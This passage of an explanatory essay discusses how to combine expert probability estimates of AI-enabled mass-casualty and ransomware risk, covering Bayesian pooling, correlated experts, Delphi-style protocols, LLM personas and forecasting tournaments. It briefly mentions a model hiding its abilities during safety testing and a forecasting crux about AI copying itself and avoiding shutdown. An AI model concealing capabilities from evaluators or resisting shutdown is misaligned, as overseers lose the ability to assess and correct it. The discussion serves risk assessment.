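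The rule matches a full Bayesian calculation only if an expert is q/(1 − q) times as likely to report q when the event will happen as when it won't. One of many ways to meet this condition is for the chance of reporting q to be proportional to q if the event will happen and to 1 − q if it won't. An expert who rounds to the nearest tenth would then have a 7/55 chance of reporting 70% in the first case and a 3/55 chance in the second. The experts' reports must also be independent once we know whether the event happens. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Franz Dietrich showed that under similar conditions, when the opinions are about objective chance, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

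The basic rule treats a report of 50% as no evidence and anything lower as evidence against the event. This is badly wrong for rare dangers. Multiplying the five experts' odds gives a chance of about one in three trillion, because even E's 10% counts as strong evidence against an attack. Easwaran and colleagues fix this by moving the *break-even point*, the report that would leave the decision maker's opinion unchanged. For example, if three friends in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time, all say there is an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, the basic rule gives 98.5%. With a break-even point of 80%, the answer stays at 80%, since none of them has learned anything about Saturday.

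An analyst who plans to multiply the experts' odds should collect everyone's answers before the experts talk to each other. In another example, three people start at 80%, 60% and 60%, and together their opinions support 90%. If the two at 60% compare notes first, each moves to 69%. The third person then hears both of them and arrives at 95%, because each of the 60% opinions has been counted twice.

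### How much should each expert move the answer?

Suppose all five experts in the running panel started from 0.1%. E's evidence then multiplied the odds by 111, D's by 10 and C's by 3, while B's left them unchanged and A's divided them by 10. If the evidence is independent, these factors can be multiplied together. Their product is about 336, which raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 25%. That is two and a half times E's 10%, the highest of the five answers.

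The 25% and the measurement model's 0.24% come from the same formula with different weights. Kahn builds on models by Simon French and Dennis Lindley that need no "true" log-odds. The decision maker imagines one bell curve for an expert's log-odds in years with an attack and another, equally wide, for years without. Bayes' rule then gives

new log-odds = prior log-odds + Σ wᵢ × (expert i's log-odds − prior log-odds).

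If the experts are independent and unbiased (meaning that the prior lies midway between the centres of the two curves), the weight w is the distance between the centres divided by the curves' variance. A weight of 1 means the decision maker would adopt the expert's figure if that expert were the only one, and a lower weight means the expert is overconfident.

| Assumption, starting from 0.1% | Weight on each expert | Result |
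|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings of one number | 0.15 | 0.24% (median) |
| Log pool | 0.20 | 0.32% |
| Odds typically 10 times higher before an attack | 0.37 | 0.85% |
| Independent evidence, perfectly calibrated | 1 | 25% |

With a standard deviation of 2.5, a weight of 1 requires experts' odds to be typically about 500 times higher in years with an attack than in other years. I know of no reason to think any panel can predict that well.

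Nobody has seen an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack, so nobody can measure how far experts' estimates of one are from the truth. Experts who read the same papers also don't form their opinions independently, which further reduces the weight a decision maker should give those opinions.

### Where the missing likelihood comes from

With seed questions, a decision maker could estimate each expert's bias and error variance directly, and could use experts whom Cooke's model discards. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, point out that a consistently biased expert gets a low accuracy score and little influence under Cooke's model, though correcting the bias could make their answers useful. They also describe a correction for overconfidence that stretches an expert's range around the median. If an expert gives a median of 30% and a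 range of 20% to 40%, and past answers suggest that the range should be twice as wide, the corrected range is 10% to 50%.

Without seed questions, an analyst can estimate the variance of the experts' errors from how far apart their answers are. A *hierarchical model* does this by treating the errors as draws from a common distribution. *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation* (Albert, Donnet and colleagues, 2012) builds such models with separate levels for variation within and between experts, and applies one to the dose of *Listeria* bacteria that makes mice ill. The models can also group experts who tend to think alike. Hartley and French note that this approach did not settle how to find the groups or how to correct experts with known calibration problems.

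The running panel's log-odds have a standard deviation of 2.6, close to the 2.5 assumed above. With only five answers, the 95% range for the true standard deviation is 1.6 to 7.5. This uncertainty has little effect on the mean probability, which is 0.35% with an error of 1.6 and 0.55% with an error of 7.5. Less reliable experts give a higher mean because their answers do less to rule out the high values in the prior.

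This method is more likely to mislead when the experts agree, because they may all be relying on one influential estimate. If the five experts had answered 0.25%, 0.28%, 0.30%, 0.32% and 0.35%, an analyst who took the spread at face value would put the true chance between about 0.27% and 0.33%.

Bias matters far more than error variance. The next table uses the original prior and error but adds a bias shared by the whole panel.

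| Assumed bias of the whole panel | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Understates the odds tenfold | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Understates the odds threefold | 0.56% | 0.88% |
| None | 0.24% | 0.39% |
| Overstates the odds threefold | 0.11% | 0.17% |
| Overstates the odds tenfold | 0.04% | 0.07% |

The mean varies by a factor of about 30 and rises above the 1% threshold if the panel understates the odds by a factor of 3.5.

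No analysis of the five answers can show which row is right. If every expert reports θ + b plus a random error, the answers depend on θ and b only through their sum. A panel average of −5.74 fits a true value of −5.74 with no bias exactly as well as it fits −8.04 with a bias of 2.30. The differences between experts don't help, because a shared b cancels out when one answer is subtracted from another. Adding experts doesn't help either, because it only makes the estimate of the sum more precise. A hundred experts with the same average would narrow the 90% range to between 0.21% and 0.47%, but the shared bias would remain unknown.

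An analyst could correct for the bias measured on questions that now have answers, but the direction of that bias varies. Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the odds that novices with models would succeed nearly seven times too high. Applying that correction to the running panel would lower the mean to 0.09%. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and domain experts gave low probabilities to the four AI results that occurred, which suggests a correction upwards.

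### Whose prior, and is it worth the trouble?

Critics most often object to the prior. French, in *Introduction to Expert Judgement*, asks whose probability a model of expert judgment contains. Hartley and French distinguish two cases. In the first, a particular decision maker is close enough to the analysis to state a prior. In the second, the analysis aims to find what a "rational scientist" would believe after hearing the experts, so the prior should contain as little information as possible. With an almost flat prior, the running panel's median is 0.32%, the same as the log pool, and the mean is 0.59%.

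For this panel, the choice of prior has a modest effect. Raising the centre of the prior a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, raises the mean only from 0.22% to 0.67%. The prior has much more influence under the multiplicative rule, because every expert's answer is compared with it. If the experts had started from 1% instead of 0.1%, multiplying their evidence would give 0.003% instead of 25%.

A more serious objection is that the method is circular. People consult experts because they don't understand a subject, yet the method requires them to judge how reliable those experts are. The prior may also come from the experts. A regulator who got the figure of 0.1% from B's published work, and then updates on B's answer, has counted B twice. The decision maker can avoid this by recording where the prior came from and not updating on the answers of any expert who contributed to it. There is no similar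 fix for not knowing how reliable the experts are, but equal weighting has the same problem, because an unadjusted average implicitly assumes that the experts have no shared bias.

The method also treats experts as measuring instruments, which assumes that they report honestly. Valsecchi contrasts it with game theory, where an adviser chooses what to say to influence the decision. In a classic model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, an adviser whose interests differ from the decision maker's reveals only a coarse version of the information in equilibrium. A regulator could allow for this by assuming that a developer's employees understate the danger, but employees who expected the correction could raise or lower their answers to offset it. Hartley and French add that adjusting experts' figures may make the experts less accountable for them.

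Finally, applying Bayes' rule in full takes a lot of work. Easwaran and colleagues calculate that a person with two colleagues and opinions about two propositions would need to consider more than 300,000 combinations when the colleagues answer in multiples of 0.1. Hartley and French attribute the limited use of Bayesian methods in practice to the difficulty of specifying likelihoods and to excessive sensitivity to the inputs. For a panel like this one, the normal model needs only four numbers: the centre and width of the prior, the experts' typical error and their shared bias. A regulator can publish all four, and a critic who thinks the panel understates the odds tenfold can change one of them and see the mean rise from 0.39% to 2.1%.

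## How much does agreement count when experts share their sources?

The calculation that gave the decision maker a median of 0.24% assumed that the five experts' errors were independent. If all five had relied on the same misleading laboratory trial, they would be wrong in the same direction, and their five answers would provide little more evidence than one.

Experts on AI risk share many sources. Only a few trials have measured uplift, and most people in the field have read them. Many also attend the same workshops, have the same employers or funders, and know one another's published estimates. For example, Murray and colleagues thank Righetti among their advisers and reviewers.

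The studies themselves add to the overlap in experts' sources. Murray and colleagues give every expert the same base rates, incident reports and historical cases. Lorenz and Fritz report that the experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* started from supplied estimates of the risk without AI. Any error in those estimates would carry over into every answer. Experts also share test results. Testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model may hide them, and Murray and colleagues warn that either problem would lead to underestimates across all risk models.

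### Shared evidence, shared bias and conformity

Experts can sensibly rely on the same evidence and all be wrong in the same way. Active Site's trial was small, and if its estimate of uplift was too low, the estimates of everyone who relied on it would be too low as well. Running another trial would help correct this, but asking more people who had read the first one would not.

Experts share a bias when they tend to interpret any evidence in the same direction, perhaps because they had similar training. New evidence may not correct the bias, since the same people will interpret that too. The panel needs members with a different background, or a correction based on past errors.

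Conformity means reporting something other than what one believes. *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts* (Hartley and French, 2021) lists fear of being an outlier and of being held accountable later among the pressures that can distort answers. If E believes the risk is 10% but reports 1% to avoid looking alarmist, the panel never learns E's real estimate. Collecting answers in private helps with conformity but not with shared evidence or bias.

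When experts agree because they have read the same evidence, their agreement at least shows that several competent people understood it in the same way, which it wouldn't show if they had copied one another.

### Five experts worth one and a half

Suppose each of n experts makes errors with variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

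σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of k independent experts has a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of experts:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If n equally accurate experts make errors with correlation ρ, their average is worth that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives this result and calls the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide "remarkably low". With a correlation of 0.6, five experts are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. Adding more experts can never raise this above 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here, so even the 272 experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey would be worth only 1.66. The limit exists because averaging doesn't reduce the errors that all the experts share.

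The next table repeats the log-odds calculation for the running panel, with the same prior and the same error of 2.5 for each expert.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of experts | Median | Mean | Probability that the true chance exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.24% | 0.39% | 7% |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 0.19% | 0.45% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.48% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.16% | 0.50% | 12% |
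| Before hearing the panel | 0 | 0.10% | 0.64% | 12% |

As the correlation between the experts rises, the decision maker learns less from them, so the median falls and the mean rises, both moving back towards their values in the prior.

A regulator who looks at the median would therefore find a correlated panel more reassuring than an independent one, even though correlation raises the expected harm. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, a correlation of 0.6 raises expected deaths from about 390 to about 480 a year. A regulator who tolerated a 0.4% annual chance of an attack would accept the model if the experts were independent, but not if their correlation were 0.6.

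The rise in the mean depends on the wide prior. With a prior half as wide, the same correlation lowers the mean from 0.22% to 0.19%, because the decision maker already thought very high values were unlikely.

Correlation matters far more if the analyst multiplies the experts' evidence. Kahn shows that for n experts with the same pairwise correlation ρ, each expert's usual weight should be divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Starting from 0.1%, multiplying the running panel's evidence gave 25%, but a correlation of 0.6 cuts that to 0.55%. In Kahn's simulations, the accuracy of a rule that assumed independence fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts increased. The linear pool stays at 2.28% whatever the correlation, as long as it is the same for every pair, though the correlation does affect how much confidence the pool deserves.

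### How correlated are real experts?

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites earlier studies that found high correlations between experts' forecasts. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell in a year, the average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Studies of sports forecasters found correlations of up to 0.97.

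The formula needs the correlation between experts' errors, however, so correlations between their forecasts can't be used directly. Cooke (2025) points out in *Wisdom or Madness* that experts forecasting the same quantity will agree to some extent just because it is the same quantity. For example, every volcanologist will give a large number for the volume of an eruption in cubic metres and a small one for the weekly growth of a lava dome in metres.

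Cooke used 40 past panels with seed questions (questions with known answers) and recorded where each true value fell within each expert's distribution. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. At that level, five experts provide about as much information as two independent ones, and no panel provides more than 2.6 independent experts would. Experts' medians tended to fall on the same side of the true value, but the experts were much less alike in whether their 90% ranges contained it.

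Agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts whose hits and misses matched their colleagues' were usually the better ones in panels that were well calibrated overall, and the worse ones in poorly calibrated panels. As Cooke says, this is hardly surprising, but it makes agreement on an AI panel hard to interpret without knowing whether the panel is well calibrated.

Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study in the TU Delft database. Correlations between experts were more common than correlations among one expert's own answers. In the studies that had correlations, models that included them forecast better. However, all of those studies had seed questions with known answers.

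Broomell and Budescu attribute the correlations between experts mainly to overlap in the information itself. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available sources and adds some random error. Suppose B and D both rely on a trial and a benchmark, whose errors are unrelated and equally large. B gives the trial two-thirds of the weight and the benchmark one-third, and D does the reverse. If neither adds random error, their errors have a correlation of 0.8, even though they disagree about which source matters more. If the two sources' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between B's and D's errors rises to 0.93.

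In the same model, random error lowers the correlation, so careless experts look more independent than careful ones. An analyst shouldn't choose experts for low correlation alone.

### Agreement on the truth can look like shared error

On a single question without a known answer, the spread between experts reflects only the errors they don't share, which have a variance of σ²(1 − ρ). The panel's standard deviation of 2.6 fits independent experts with a typical error σ of 2.6. It fits equally well if the correlation ρ is 0.6 and the typical error is 4.1, or if they are 0.9 and 8.2.

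The table above used an error of 2.5, which was too low. If the correlation is 0.6 and the five answers are as spread out as we'd expect from such a panel, the error should be about 4. The median then falls further, to 0.14%, and the mean rises to 0.55%.

Even across many questions, the correlation between experts' answers doesn't show whether they share knowledge or share errors. Suppose the true log-odds vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 3, and the experts make independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.5. Their answers will have a correlation of 9/(9 + 6.25), or 0.59, because they all follow the truth. Experts who knew nothing and copied from the same bad source could produce the same correlation.

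Experts' answers can still show whose thinking is similar. Merrick, van Dorp and Singh learned about the dependence between experts from their responses in a risk assessment of Washington State's ferries. Hartley and French sort experts into groups by how similar their answers are. On a panel about a large Icelandic eruption, 14 experts formed three groups of four, with two people on their own. On a panel about invasive carp in Lake Erie, ten experts formed groups of six, three and one. Hartley and French formed the groups using seed questions, which have known answers, but note that the target questions would also work. Members of a group may agree because they share a source or because they are all right, and the grouping doesn't show which.

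### Who accepts the invitation

Choosing the panel can create a shared bias before anyone answers. Suppose equal numbers of people in a field hold each of the five invented experts' views. A large panel that represented the field would have a linear pool of 2.28%. If people who think like E accepted invitations a quarter as often as everyone else, perhaps because they distrusted the developer running the study, the pool would be 0.92%, below the danger threshold. If instead people who think like A and B accepted a quarter as often, because they found the subject far-fetched, the pool would be 3.2%. Inviting more people in the same way would make the result look more precise without correcting the bias.

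The workload also affects who takes part. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of expertise. They expect experts in both AI and biology to be even rarer than experts in both AI and cybersecurity. People whose employers won't spare them, or won't let them discuss unpublished tests, are unlikely to take part.

A panel's organisers can publish how many people they invited from each field and type of employer, and how many declined. They can also ask those who declined for a single numerical estimate. If the median of those estimates is close to the panel's, selection bias is less of a worry, though some people will refuse to give even that.

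### Five personas on one model

Murray and colleagues also tried language models, partly because experts are scarce. They prompted a single model to play five cybersecurity experts, such as a "red team operator" who simulates attacks for large companies, and averaged the five estimates. To vary the answers, they wrote detailed profiles of the experts and made the model's output more random. But random variation adds no evidence, and averaging cancels it out while leaving any error the model makes in all five roles.

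Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the personas affected the answers. On the ransomware questions, answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, while answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas saw a summary of the panel's answers and reasons, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4.

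These figures allow a rough estimate of the effective number. If the differences are roughly bell-shaped, a gap between models twice as large as the gap within one implies a correlation of at least 0.75 between personas on the same model. Five personas are then worth about 1.2 independent models, and hardly more than one after feedback. In another test, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the varied security experts with five identical superforecasters, and the panel's estimates moved by 3.0 points on GPT-5.1 and 1.9 on Claude Opus 4.1. By comparison, the two human panels that had answered the same questions differed by 16.6 points.

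Even 1.2 is too high if different companies' models make the same mistakes, as they sometimes do. Four of the five personas on each model misread the ransom question in the same way. On a test task called "Unbreakable", both models gave estimates of 51% to 61%, while the human experts gave 30% to 39%. The human experts had noticed that the task's recorded solving time made it look harder than it was, and Lorenz and Fritz think this may explain the gap. Both models also put the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under strong warming at about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human panel's 120. Nobody yet knows who is right about the ice, but a second model that agrees with the first is not a fully independent check.

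Using several models is still better than inventing more personas. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between models and the spread of first-round answers as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel.

### Looking for different evidence

An organiser can often gain more by recruiting someone with different information than by recruiting the most accurate person available. Broomell and Budescu give a formula from Robin Hogarth for how well a panel's average tracks the truth. If five experts' estimates each have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and 0.6 with one another, their average has a correlation of 0.61 with the truth. If the five are slightly less accurate, at 0.45, but have a correlation of only 0.3 with one another, their average reaches 0.68. On an AI panel, someone who has investigated real attackers therefore tends to add more than another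 person who has read the same trials as everyone else. But on some questions, such as how many people would attempt an attack, there may be little separate evidence to find.

Briefing everyone fully also has a drawback, because in Broomell and Budescu's model, adding sources that all the experts use makes their opinions more alike. An organiser could collect estimates before and after the briefing to see how much of the agreement came from it. Collecting first answers before any discussion protects them from the group's influence, but not from the influence of estimates the experts had already read.

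The most useful record lists what each expert relied on and the answer each would have given without the main source. Pivoting tries to infer this from experts' predictions of one another. The analyst can then average within each group of experts who share a source before averaging across groups. If A, B and C all relied on one trial, while D and E each had separate evidence, the linear pool rises from 2.28% to 3.7%. If D and E took their figures from the same published scenario and the others worked separately, the pool instead falls to 1.5%. This grouping overcorrects if members of a group also had their own evidence, so the analyst should report the pool with and without it.

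Hartley and French warn that even the experts may not know why their answers are correlated, so such lists will be incomplete. Grouping experts by similar answers needs no lists, but it gives extra weight to anyone who disagrees with the rest. E would gain weight this way even without knowing anything the others don't, whereas similarity weights would penalise E for disagreeing. Hartley and French reduce that risk by using seed questions to correct each expert's answers before combining the groups, but an AI panel usually cannot do this.

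## Does discussion bring experts to a better common answer?

Experts who have different evidence can tell each other about it. If D has studied real attackers and B has run laboratory trials, each might learn something from the other that no formula could recover from their two estimates. But B could also defer to D because D is more senior. Analysts therefore use procedures that let experts share evidence while limiting social pressure. The main procedures differ in how much they rely on a formula to combine the experts' judgments at the end.

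### Delphi, Sheffield and IDEA

Between the rounds of a *Delphi* study, participants usually see only an anonymous summary of the panel's answers and reasons. They may never meet, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without either knowing. Delphi doesn't force agreement, and the organiser usually takes the median or mean of the final answers.

The summary shown to the experts can change the result. Suppose the organiser tells the five invented experts that the panel's median is 0.3%, and each moves halfway towards it in log-odds. The highest estimate falls from a thousand times the lowest to about 33 times, and the linear pool falls from 2.28% to 0.57%. If the organiser instead reports the mean and each expert moves halfway towards that, the pool is 1.6%. The two results are on opposite sides of the 1% danger threshold, although nobody has learned anything about attackers.

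The *Sheffield Elicitation Framework*, or SHELF, brings the experts together with a facilitator. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the experts practise on a toy problem, then declare their interests and the evidence they are relying on. Each privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, shows everyone the curves and asks why they differ. Formulas are used only to fit curves, so the group itself has to agree on a single one. The facilitator then explains what that curve implies so that the experts can correct it.

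The facilitator asks what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so experts can accept the agreed curve without giving up their private views. The answer depends on how the observer combines the opinions, so the group is also choosing a pooling rule, perhaps without noticing. An observer who thought each of the five invented experts equally likely to have the right model would settle on 2.28%. One who treated their estimates as independent, noisy readings of one number, with the earlier prior, would settle on 0.39%.

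The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which each participant gives their own final answer. Participants study the question and answer alone, see one another's answers, discuss them to clear up ambiguities, share evidence and test reasons, and then answer again. For each quantity they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The analyst pools the second answers, usually with equal weights, so E can still answer 10% after the discussion and keep a fifth of the weight. In the version that Murray and colleagues use for AI risk, participants also do calibration exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning.

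### Better answers, or only closer ones?

On questions with known answers, structured feedback has mostly helped. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Delphi panels did better than plain averages of individual answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. If Delphi were no better than a plain average, it would win at least 12 of the 14 comparisons that weren't ties less than 1% of the time. Delphi panels also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, and many of the studies tested students instead of experts.

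Feedback can also bring people's answers closer together without making them more accurate. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues paid 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as Swiss crime figures five times in a row. Among students who saw other people's estimates between rounds, answers converged and confidence rose, but collective error did not fall.

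In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) showed participants the average answer of the people they were connected to, then let them revise their own. When everyone had equally many connections, the group's average moved towards the truth, because people with worse first answers tended to revise more. When one person was connected to everybody, the outcome depended heavily on that person's answer.

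Discussion helps if the people who know more change their answers less than the others do. Suppose the truth is 12 and two people answer 10 and 30, an average of 20. If both move halfway to the average, they answer 15 and 25, and the average is still 20. If the first moves a tenth of the way and the second moves six-tenths, they answer 11 and 24, and the average improves to 17.5. On AI dangers, the people who change their answers least may instead be those who have defended a position in public for years.

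Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with formulas, using the three motor neurone disease specialists and their ten seed questions. For each question, the analysts set the classical model's weights using the other nine. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the third.

| Method | Squared error of the median | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
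| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF scored best on two of the three measures, and its ranges tended to be narrower than those of the formulas. This is weak evidence, since it comes from three people and ten questions. The specialists had answered the same questions alone before the meeting, so SHELF gave them a second attempt. Some of the improvement seems to have come from reading the questions more carefully. On two of them, the group moved closer to the truth after reconsidering the time period. A fairer comparison would also apply the formulas to a second set of private answers.

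### Two groups, two agreements

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA to study one step of a cyberattack on a large company. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with help from an AI model if a given hacking exercise were the hardest the model could solve. They gave the experts a figure of 25% for the chance without AI. The five exercises came from Cybench, a set of hacking tests rated for difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.

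Nine experts took part, in two groups that separated colleagues from the same organisation. For each exercise they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise their answers. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misread the question, and two others left after the first hour, so there are seven answers for each of the first two exercises and five for each of the rest. The group averages below are calculated from the published individual answers.

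| Fastest human time | Group A, first answer | Group A, final answer | Group B, first answer | Group B, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% | 42% | 27% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% | 72% | 38% | 38% |

Most experts barely changed their answers after each discussion. Across the 29 pairs of first and final answers, the median change was one percentage point, and ten answers didn't change. The largest change came from a member of Group B who lowered their answer on the easiest exercise from 75% to 30%.

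Yet the two groups' final answers were far apart. On the fourth exercise, Group A's answers ran from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it, while Group B's two remaining members both settled on 33%. Differences between the groups accounted for 64% of the variation in the first answers and 98% in the final ones. If Murray and colleagues had invited only one of the groups, they would have reported a near-consensus on the hardest exercise, at 72% with Group A or 38% with Group B.

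Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware work involves many connected problems. Both arguments are sensible, but the groups discussed them separately.

Discussion probably influenced the experts more than the small changes within each exercise suggest, because their first answers on later exercises came after they had discussed earlier ones. On the last exercise, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had suggested asking whether the task was "representative of a real network environment" and paying less attention to its difficulty. But there were too few experts to show that discussion caused the split, and the groups already differed at the start by about five points if we leave out the 75%.

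Murray and colleagues averaged all the final answers and fitted a curve through the results. For the hardest exercise, the mean is 58%, more than ten points from every expert's own answer. They estimate that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

### More time and a whole attack

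*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extended the protocol from one step to a full model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each had to make 50 best guesses, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability, and give a range, a confidence level and a reason for each guess. The experts worked alone in both rounds, and superforecasters led an online workshop for them in between.

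The workshop revealed where the experts disagreed. Some expected AI to bring in many new attackers, while others replied that joining a ransomware gang takes money and a reputation as well as technical skill. They disagreed more about whether AI would help attackers get paid. A model might write more persuasive demands in the victim's language, but company policy and professional negotiators may matter more, and a coding test provides little information about their effect.

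The experts also differed in how consistently they gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. For each expert, the study measured the correlation between the width of the ranges and this distance. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A low correlation may be a sign of overconfidence, though an expert with decisive private evidence would have good reason to give a narrow range far from the average.

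The study pools the answers by repeatedly picking an expert at random, each with equal probability, and drawing every factor from that expert's answers. This produces a linear pool of nine complete models, like averaging B's and E's final products instead of averaging each parameter first. It preserves the experts' disagreement, including its effect on the total. The pooled distribution of yearly losses is so skewed that its mean lies above the 75th percentile, so the expected loss depends heavily on the highest estimates.

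### Four months of argument about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave its 169 participants four months, and an incentive, to persuade each other. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group, either superforecasters or domain experts, then worked in teams that mixed the two, and finally read another team's reasoning.

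Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that domain experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views on AI. At the end, the median domain expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

They argue that this would be puzzling if participants were updating on one another's evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and ran little risk of soon being proved wrong. In support, they note that people strongly worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. This pattern fits motivated reasoning, but also a sincere belief that the danger will come late. The main arguments had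 also been public for years, so four months of debate may have given many participants little new evidence.

In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) followed up with a smaller group to find out why the two sides continue to disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about AI took part for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between their views can't be used to estimate how much experts in general disagree.

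| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, broadly defined | 30% | 40% |

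Even the fall from 25% to 20% was only partly due to persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The last rows of the table suggest that timing explains much of it. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and saw a substantial chance of severe harm over a thousand years, but the sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct. They also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did, who doubted that such arguments could predict anything.

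The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

Arithmetic partly explains such small effects. A coherent person's probability today is the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after learning the answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a concerned expert at 25% and a sceptic at 0.1% both give a discovery a 20% chance. If it happens they move to 45% and 0.4%, and if it doesn't they move to 20% and 0.025%. The gap grows to 44.6 points or shrinks to about 20, but on average it stays at 24.9. Unless an answer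 could leave the sceptic with the higher probability, the two can expect the gap to narrow on average only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

Scientists who collaborate with their opponents seem to change their minds somewhat more often. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% called it complicated. But these scientists often had new results from joint studies to discuss. New results can also change AI forecasters' views, as the laboratory trial of novices did.

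### Agreement that nobody can check

A might move from 0.01% to 0.3% because D produced records of attempted attacks, or because A saw that the median was 0.3%. In the first case, A has learned something and can say what it was. In the second, the panel has lost an independent opinion and gained no evidence. Since the final answers are identical, an analyst can tell the two cases apart only by keeping the first answers and asking everyone who revised what changed their mind.

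Even after a good discussion, a narrower spread of estimates is a poor measure of the remaining error. Experts who have pooled their evidence will have better estimates on average, but their errors will also be more alike, which lowers the effective number of experts. The analyst can reasonably use the best guesses from the last round, but should also report the spread from the first.

Running two separate groups, as the malware workshop did by accident, gives a further check. If both groups reach the same figure, it is less likely to be the result of a dominant speaker or a chance remark, although both could still be relying on the same flawed trial. If the figures differ, the organiser can share each group's reasons with the other and ask for a third round. Influence from outside the room is harder to remove. In the adversarial collaboration, one highly informative crux for both sides was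 whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks participants would mostly take such a change as a sign of new evidence, but if many experts reason this way, a few who change their minds early could sway the others even without new evidence.

Disagreement can be more useful than agreement if it shows what to measure. The malware groups disagreed about whether solving hacking exercises helps with real attacks. Murray and colleagues concluded that more such exercises would not settle the question, and they recommend tests closer to the real task, such as trials that compare what people can do with and without a model.

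## How should biosecurity specialists, machine learning researchers and superforecasters be combined?

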